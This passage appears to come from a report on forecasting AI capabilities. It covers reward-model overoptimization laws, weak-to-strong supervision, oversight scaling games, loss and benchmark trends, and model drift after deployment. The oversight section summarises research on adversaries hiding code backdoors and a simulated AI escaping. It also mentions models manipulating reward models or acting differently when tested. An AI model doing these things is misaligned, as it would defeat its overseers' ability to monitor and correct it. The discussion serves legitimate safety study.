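- R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. A team could therefore estimate how far it can safely optimize against a larger reward model. The table uses invented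 constants, with α at 0.8, to show the effect of halving β.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score, β = 0.2 | Gain in gold score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 | 1.53 |

The smaller reward model's score keeps rising after the gold score has peaked, so a team that watched only the smaller model's score would miss the gold score's decline. In one case, the prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the small model scored one about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34.

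Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000 before seeing them. They describe the predictions as accurate, but this sixtyfold increase in n raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

There is less evidence on the team's question, which is about a more capable assistant. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was almost the same. This is encouraging, but it comes from only two model sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for models that can.

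*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later tested the reinforcement-learning formula on methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how results depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), based on choosing the largest of many random numbers. If the rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers is on average about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't support a gain much above σ√(2 ln(2M)), however hard one optimizes.

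Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, and a straight line in log M explained 99.0%. To repeat the improvement from increasing 600 comparisons to 300,000, a team would need about 1.2 billion comparisons if the first line is right and 150 million if the second is. Tests on the larger reward models favoured the first. All the answers were sampled from one 4-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show what happens when the assistant becomes more capable.

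### Strong models with weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues varied the gap between supervisor and model directly. They used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in pre-training compute, and followed three steps for each task:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including its mistakes.
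3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the model with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training | Effect of the best simple addition |
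|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Clear improvement, especially for larger students |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points more |

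The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already knows much of what the task requires, so even flawed labels can bring out that knowledge. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less of it on chess. Students recovered the least when predicting preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

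The addition that worked best on the language tasks rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor. It did slightly worse than plain training for small students and much better when the gap between student and supervisor was large. A team that tried it only on small models would probably have dropped it. Training in stages, with each model supervising a slightly larger one, helped on chess but had little benefit on the language tasks and none on preferences.

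When the gap was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best point raised the share recovered on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that point required correct labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability. The theoretical bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise imply that the student should not train too long on the supervisor's labels, and also that the supervisor must itself generalize well.

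### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues modelled oversight as a game between an overseer and a usually stronger adversary. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), they gave each language model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and a player's chance of winning depends only on the difference in ratings. The overseer wins with probability

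1/(1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating)/400)),

which is 50% for equal ratings and 9% for an overseer 400 points behind.

They then related these ratings to each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. They modeled skill at a game as flat until a player is capable enough to play, then rising in a straight line with general ability, and leveling off when further ability no longer helps. The slopes show whether greater general ability helps the overseer or the adversary more.

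In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but the process works only if all of them do. Suppose the overseer's and adversary's Elo scores at the oversight task each rise one point for every point of general ability, and the overseer has a 200-point advantage over an adversary of equal general ability. If the target is 500 general points stronger than the first overseer, overseeing it in one step succeeds 15% of the time. With two equal steps, each succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. The overall success rate falls to 16% with three steps and 14% with four.

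The last column of the table gives the success rates Engels and colleagues calculated for nested oversight when the target is 400 general points stronger than the first overseer.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseers improve, adversaries don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret villain among the players | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
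| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | Both improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improve, adversaries barely do | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger targets. They come from applying the formula to the fitted lines, not from running a chain of models. Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. They might not, because if a trusted model missed a problem in its successor, the successor might miss the same kind of problem in the next model.

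The slopes also need careful interpretation. In Backdoor Code, stronger adversaries did better because more of their altered programs worked as planned, not because they hid the flaws better. The adversary's slope might therefore flatten once nearly all the programs work, or steepen if later models also learn to hide flaws. In Wargames, models only described how they would escape, and another model judged whether they had succeeded. The debate result comes from one set of questions, and neither side improved much on another set.

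### What would count against these experiments

Each experiment uses existing models in place of people or future models, and these substitutions could be wrong in ways that further experiments might reveal. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than the students copied a small model's. The students' pre-training text, which humans wrote, also probably included similar tasks, so the students' abilities may have been easier to bring out than abilities beyond human level would be. Burns and colleagues suggest having primary-school children supervise today's strongest models. If students recovered much less of the gap when supervised by children than by equally accurate small models, the experiments with small models would be a poor guide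 to human supervision.

A team could test the over-optimization result by training assistants of many sizes against the same reward model. If larger assistants reached their peak gold score at a smaller KL divergence, or if the gap between the two reward models' scores widened with size, the result from two sizes would not hold in general. Replacing the gold model with human judges would test the assumption that people's preferences behave like a larger reward model's.

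Researchers could easily test the oversight curves against how often newer models win in each role. If more capable debaters started to mislead judges more often, the 51.7% estimate would be too high.

All these checks assume that the models don't act differently because someone is testing them. Models that did could produce the predicted results at every size and still behave differently in use.

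## Trends across released models

The team can also look beyond its own experiments. Developers have released hundreds of language models since 2019, and on several measures the best of them have improved along a fairly straight line. Extending that line takes almost no work, and the team can do it even for abilities that small models don't have.

Trends across released models are a different kind of evidence from experiments, because developers change the architecture, data, compute and post-training together from one model to the next. When Wen and colleagues compared optimizers, by contrast, they trained every model on the same data with the same architecture, so a difference in loss came from the optimizer or its settings. The tests used on released models also change as the old ones become too easy. Developers also choose which models to release, and a trend in record scores leaves out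 every model that didn't set a record.

A trend across released models can stay steady even though each method behind it eventually stops improving scores. Suppose developers introduce one new method a year, and each adds 8 points to the best score in its first year, 4 in its second and nothing after that. From the second year on, the best score rises by 12 points every year. Extending this trend assumes that developers will keep inventing new methods. The trend doesn't show whether any particular method has gains left.

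### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its main language models since GPT-3.5 in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post reported them as log-perplexity, another name for the loss per token. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains that this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the text. OpenAI used its own computer code as the text, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training.

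The third column of the table converts each loss L into e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token | Abilities OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
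| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These are losses of base models, before post-training. The loss changed little for almost three years after GPT-4, except that the larger GPT-4.5 had a lower one, and GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3 and dropped steeply during 2026. Extending the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of about 0.9 for 2026, far above the 0.76 that OpenAI reached. OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

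Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted from the number that a model at 0.91 would reason usefully in steps or that one at 0.76 would solve open problems. OpenAI had been testing its models on such problems for more than a year, and the important results began when it switched to the model at 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them.

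That expectation combines two forecasts. The first, that the loss will reach 0.70, is easy to check. The second, that impressive new abilities will appear, is hard to score because almost any such ability would count as a success. Even if the second forecast is right, it doesn't help a team that needs to know whether its model will be able to do a particular job.

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and cross them only when their ability to monitor AI systems has reached a specified milestone. He lists four problems with using loss in this way:

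- Developers train on different data and test on different text, so their losses are hard to compare.
- The loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- The loss misses advances made outside pre-training. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.
- Nobody knows the floor. Progress in the loss will appear to slow as models approach it, although Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger jumps in ability there.

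OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though their loss hardly moved. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports the length of task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. That length rose sixtyfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. Most of that improvement must have come from post-training, particularly from training models to reason.

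The interpretation of the recent drop depends on the floor, which is unknown. If the floor is 0.60, the model at 0.76 has 0.16 of avoidable loss, and lowering the loss to 0.70 would remove about three-eighths of it. If the floor is 0.69, the same step would remove six-sevenths of the avoidable loss, and no model could reach 0.68. As with the scaling laws of Lourie and colleagues, the measurements so far are not enough to tell which floor is closer to the truth.

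### Objections to the loss figures

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If a model's total surprise over a file is 100 units and the file has 100 tokens, the loss is 1.00 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 90 tokens, the loss rises to 1.11, even though the model predicts the file equally well. A change like this could hide progress and make part of the curve look flat. It would not explain the drop in 2026 if OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer throughout.

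The choice of text also matters, as Lourie, Hu and Cho found when they measured the loss of web-trained models on code. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data, its models' loss on code would fall by more than the models improved in general. OpenAI says code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. It chose its own codebase as the test text because it relies on that measure most today. A company that has compared its models on one small test set for years may also have favoured choices that happen to suit that set.

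According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind point out that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. A model also gets a low loss when it predicts a common misconception that appears in its test text.

Microsoft has supplied the only figure from another developer that can be compared directly, because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and got permission to use OpenAI's test set. Its model MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that other developers might have to report bits per byte, which is the total surprise divided by the length of the text in bytes and so doesn't depend on the number of tokens. They would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on.

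Raschka takes the figures as evidence against some people's claim that pre-training has reached a plateau, but would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without compute on the chart, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better methods and how much from larger runs. A team choosing between methods would be interested in the part due to better methods, since the part due to larger runs might only confirm the scaling laws the team already has.

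### Combining many tests into one score

Most developers don't publish their losses, but nearly all publish test scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used the scores of about 100 public models to fit scaling laws without training anything. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few combinations of scores capture most of the differences between models. Ruan and co-authors treat these combinations as measures of underlying capability and relate them to compute in two steps:

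1. Within a family of models, which a developer trains by one recipe at several sizes, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in the height and slope of the line, because some recipes get more capability from the same compute.
2. The score on a harder task follows an S-shaped curve in capability, and all families share this curve.

The second step lets researchers use weak models from many families to help forecast the performance of a strong model from another. Ruan and co-authors found that several abilities other researchers had called emergent followed such curves and were predictable from smaller models. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from its results on simpler tests. A team with a new method still needs to train at least a few small models to find the line for its own recipe.

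The Epoch Capabilities Index combines test scores without using compute at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. A benchmark is a standard test, and the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The table shows two invented benchmarks, both with α = 4.

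| Model's capability (C) | Score on easy benchmark (D = 1.0) | Score on hard benchmark (D = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 98% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 99.97% | 88% |

The easy benchmark can't distinguish the two best models, and the hard one can barely distinguish the two worst. Suppose the model at 1.5 was tested only on the easy benchmark and the model at 2.5 only on the hard one. We can still compare them if a third model, at 2.0, was tested on both. Its easy score puts it 0.5 above the first model and its hard score puts it 0.5 below the second, so the second is 1.0 above the first.

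The difficulties and slopes are unknown too, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together with the capabilities by least squares. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Since adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, they set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0, and they set its slope to 1. The estimated capabilities were 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes an updated index on a scale with larger numbers.

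The single capability score predicts METR's task length better than a typical benchmark does. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the score and the logarithm of task length on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, reached 97%, but with only about ten models. Ho and colleagues picked the test models at random rather than by date, so the result shows that the score can fill gaps among existing models, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

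A single capability index also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than their index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A team that needs a model to interpret images could therefore choose badly if it used only the index.

Ho and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Within each of three families of Llama models, they measured how much capability rose with compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to algorithms. Their central estimate was that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of six each year. But the estimates for the three families ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because extra compute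 seemed to help the newest family less than the other two. The contribution of methods is therefore almost unknown, even though the overall trend is fairly well measured. The calculation also assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs and transformers contradict.

### Backtests of the capability index

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues tested this kind of trend by extending a line from the start of September 2024, and the line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. All the models that set records after that date were reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1. Ho and colleagues chose the date because it came just before this change, so they regard it as close to the hardest case for a straight line. A stricter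 test would also recompute every score from the results available in September 2024, because later results change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and therefore the estimated capabilities of older models.

Ho and colleagues fitted two lines instead of one and found a break in April 2024. The slope was 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast and just below the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration. When they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so the break is weak evidence by itself.

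More recent figures allow a short forecast test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, reports a rise of about 15 points a year on the published scale since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Thirteen months at 15 points a year gives 166, and Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. The older rate of about 8 points a year would have given between 158 and 159. A straight line started in 2024 therefore did well, but only the last nine months count as a real forecast, because the fit already included the models of late 2025.

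The post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions what a constant number of points per year means. It compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in ability as one from 115 to 130. The size of a point depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, so a trend that is straight under one curve could bend under another. The post also notes that the benchmarks depend on the models, because people write new tests with current models in mind and developers then work to improve their models' scores on them. The 2024 acceleration appears in both the index and METR's measurements, but if both reflect the same habits of test design, their agreement is weaker evidence that the acceleration is real.

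### A backtest on METR's time horizon

METR measures each model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the model's probability of success against the time people needed. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50%, regardless of how long the model takes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. A forecaster at the time could have used the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubled every 207 days. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's 2025 study also noted a possible acceleration in 2024, to a doubling about every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its forecast horizon is 60 minutes × 2^(346/doubling time in days).

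| Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Measured horizon divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (long-run trend) | 3.2 hours | 3.8 |
| 4 months (trend in 2024) | 7.1 hours | 1.7 |

METR measured about 12 hours. The forecast from the longer series was off by almost two doublings, although a longer series would normally seem the safer basis. The forecast from the shorter series was much closer, but in early 2025 that series contained only a few models from a single year. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. That rate would have produced a forecast of 14.8 hours, but including it in the table would be unfair because METR calculated it from models released during the year being forecast.

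METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* uses a newer set of tasks than the 2025 study. In March 2026, METR also lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, a correction described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Lowering the 12-hour estimate by 20% would still leave it at 9.6 hours, three times the long-run forecast of 3.2 hours.

Individual models also fall above or below any trend line. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been a third below the line and Claude Opus 4.6 50% above it, those deviations alone would make the second horizon 2.25 times too long relative to the first. This would explain the whole forecast error at a four-month doubling time, but not at 207 days. A better backtest would fit a line to all the models up to February 2025 and score it on every record-setting model afterwards, though that would still be only one test of one trend over one year.

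METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours. That month it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also described its June figures, for GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. The forecasts from February 2026 onwards may therefore be impossible to score until METR has longer tasks.

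*Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, also disputes what the horizon measures. It criticises the tasks as contrived and the people METR timed as a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. If those people were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem for a forecast, because horizons on ordinary work could grow at a different rate.

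### Why one task is harder to forecast than fifty

Combined measures show steady trends, but Vance (2022), in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, found little sign that single tasks do. Vance used published results for three sizes of a model to check whether the tasks that improved most between the first two sizes also improved most between the second and third. For Gopher, the sizes were a small model, 7 billion parameters and 280 billion. The correlation between the two gains was about zero on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on the subjects of MMLU. Gains leading up to Gopher didn't predict gains from Gopher to Chinchilla either. For PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, the first gain explained only 4% of the variation in the second.

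Vance had expected easy tasks to improve quickly at every step and hard ones slowly, which would give a positive correlation between successive gains. Readers replied that the scores were too noisy to show this. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so chance can move a score near 50% by about 5 points. Vance answered that noise should make the correlation negative, not zero. If the middle model is lucky on a task, the first gain on that task looks too large and the second too small by the same amount. The correlation was negative among the smallest Gopher models, which scored close to chance.

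The two effects can cancel. If the errors are independent, then

covariance of measured gains = covariance of true gains − variance of the middle model's error.

Suppose each task has the same true gain at both steps, and these gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the error in each score has the same standard deviation, the covariance is 25 − 25 = 0, even though the true gains are perfectly predictable. The effects don't have to cancel exactly in every dataset, which Vance thought unlikely, to hide this predictability. An error of 4 points would give a correlation of 0.16, and an error of 6 points would give −0.11. With about 60 tasks, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.13, so both would look much like zero.

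Vance also repeated the Gopher analysis with scores converted to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and the correlation stayed at zero. So whatever the cause, the last gain on one task, measured on one pair of models, is probably nearly useless for predicting the next. Other data might still predict it. Xu and colleagues later forecast test scores fairly accurately using many more measurements of each question. Some tasks also follow an S-shaped curve, where a large gain can come just before a plateau and a gain of zero just before a steep rise.

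Combined scores are easier to forecast because independent errors partly cancel in an average. If each of MMLU's 57 subjects has an independent error of 5 points, their average has an error of 5/√57, or about 0.7 points. Real differences between tasks also partly cancel. If one subject plateaus as another starts to improve, the average may keep rising at the same rate, and a forecaster doesn't need to predict which subjects will plateau or improve.

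Averaging doesn't cancel errors that the tasks share. If a fifth of the variance of the errors is common to all 57 subjects, the error of the average is 2.3 points, and adding more subjects can't bring it below 2.2. Reasoning models raised scores on many benchmarks at once, so a line fitted to 38 of them was still too low after September 2024.

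## Models after deployment and on newly collected data

The trends in released models continue because developers keep replacing old models with new ones. A hospital or company, however, may use one fitted model unchanged for years while its patients or customers change. The model's performance can decline for three reasons.

A model's inputs can change while the correct answers stay the same. For example, if a laboratory changes how it stains tissue, its images will have different colours, but the same tissue samples will still contain tumours. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. This happened to Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from web searches, when Google began suggesting extra search terms. The same number of sick people could then produce more searches about flu.

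People can also react to the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* points out that doctors can change the outcome between the prediction and the event. If a model warns of septic shock and early treatment prevents it, the hospital's records will show a false alarm.

More varied training data might prepare a model for a new stain. Detecting a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes requires new outcome data, and even that data can be misleading when people react to the model.

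### A second test set for ImageNet

Scores can fall even when researchers try to collect the same kind of data again. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing image classifiers on the same test images from two collections, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. They might have tuned their models to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets:

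1. They took new images from the original sources. For ImageNet, these were photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals.
2. They followed the documentation of each collection to match the mix of search terms within each class.
3. They repeated the labelling. Paid online workers checked the ImageNet candidates under the original instructions, and two of the researchers took the place of the students who had labelled CIFAR-10.
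4. They sampled 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, then tested existing models on them.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The drop on ImageNet equals about five years of progress and is far too large to be due to chance in a test on 10,000 images.

The better models tended to lose less accuracy on the new images, which suggests that tuning to the old images did not cause the fall. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a lead of one point on the old images became a lead of 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, it became a lead of 1.7 points.

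Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models' accuracy returned almost exactly to the original level. The ranking stayed much the same because the harder images lowered every model's accuracy, and whatever made a model better on the old images also helped on the new ones. The best model on the old ImageNet images came third on the new ones and the fourth-best came first, but both scored 72.2%. A team could therefore have used the old test to choose a good model, but it would have expected about 83% accuracy and got 72%.

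Language models raise a similar suspicion, because their training text may include old test questions and their answers. Questions written after the training data's cutoff date remove that advantage, but they may also be harder. An older model, whose training data end before either test appeared, can help separate the two effects. Suppose the newer model scores 80% on the old questions and 65% on the new ones, while the older model scores 50% and 45%. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by 5 points, memorised answers account for the other 10 points of the newer model's drop. That estimate could be too low, since the stronger image models lost less on harder images. The comparison fails if the questions concern events that only one of the models could have read about.

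### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether this regularity holds for other changes in the data. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on held-out data from the original source with its accuracy on data from a different source. They converted both figures to a probit scale, which replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

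With this conversion, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table shows this for four of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested. The line passes through AlexNet and PNASNet, and the last column gives its predictions for the other two.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images | Prediction from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 25.3% |
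| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | – |

A straight line through the unconverted percentages would have predicted 21.1% for Fisher vectors.

Miller and colleagues found that a line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNet and its replication, and 98.4% for satellite images, where models trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 were tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018. Changing the architecture, the settings, the length of training or the amount of data mostly moved a model along the line. Models first trained on another dataset sometimes followed a different line, as on wildlife photographs.

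When the line holds, a team can rank its models for later data by their scores on the data it already has, but it needs labels for some of the later data to find the line and forecast the models' accuracy.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels for that data. It uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without knowing the right answer. When accuracy on the new data follows a line against accuracy on the old data, agreement between neural networks often follows nearly the same line. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of the old inputs and 70% of the new ones, and another pair on 90% and 82%. The line through these points on the probit scale predicts that a model with 85% accuracy on the old data will have about 76% on the new data.

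The method doesn't work in every case, and it can't detect a mistake that all the models share. In the earlier example of two hospitals with identical X-rays but different standards for diagnosing pneumonia, the models would agree equally often at both hospitals, but their accuracy could differ by 20 points.

The line also fails for some changes in the data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, accuracy on images from the new one ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. Some artificial changes, such as adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, also broke the pattern.

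The relation can even reverse when some labels are wrong and the data contain nuisance features (input features that have nothing to do with the correct answer). *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with higher accuracy on the original data can then do worse on the new data. A model might, for example, use nuisance features to memorise the wrongly labelled examples, which may do little harm until the values of those features change and then cause many errors. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error for linear classifiers under such conditions. A team with noisy labels therefore has less reason to expect that the model with higher accuracy on the original data will also do better on new data.

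### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A held-out test can't distinguish between models that get the same score for different reasons. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out performance. Nothing in the procedure favors the model that will work best elsewhere.

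Suppose cell shape and stain darkness each identify tumours correctly 95% of the time at the hospitals that supplied the training images. A model that uses shape and a model that uses darkness would both score 95% there. At a new hospital where darkness is unrelated to tumours, the shape model would still score 95%, but the darkness model would score 50%. When Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue images from a new hospital, the scores covered this whole range.

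The spread in their results remained after they averaged ten training runs for each kind of model, so random seeds weren't its only cause. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of the images, reduced the spread but did not remove it.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training several models with the same procedure and data, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed. They compared the models on stress tests, which included new kinds of data, separate groups of patients, and pairs of inputs that differed in one respect. They found that models with equal held-out scores behaved differently on these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

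This differs from a failure that the training data make unavoidable. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks could reflect information that wasn't in the photograph, so a model had to use them to get the best held-out score. Retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault. If retrained models instead perform differently on a stress test, at least one may already be good enough, and the team can use the test to choose it.

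However, the team has to know what to test. A stress test with different stains would expose a model that relies on darkness, but not one that relies on a feature nobody has thought of.

### How fitted models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used past data to simulate deployment. They had 32 datasets: 15 on flight delays, 11 on share prices, 4 on waiting times at hospitals and 2 on the weather. On each, they tried linear regression, two methods based on decision trees, and a neural network. They repeated the following steps 20,000 times:

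1. Choose a random deployment date and train the model on the year before it.
2. Choose a random age for the model and measure its squared error on data from that much later.
3. Divide this error by the error at the time of training, so that 2 means the error has doubled.

The models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of dataset and method. Some declined gradually, and others worked well for a long time before failing abruptly. In some cases, the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while linear regression stayed accurate throughout.

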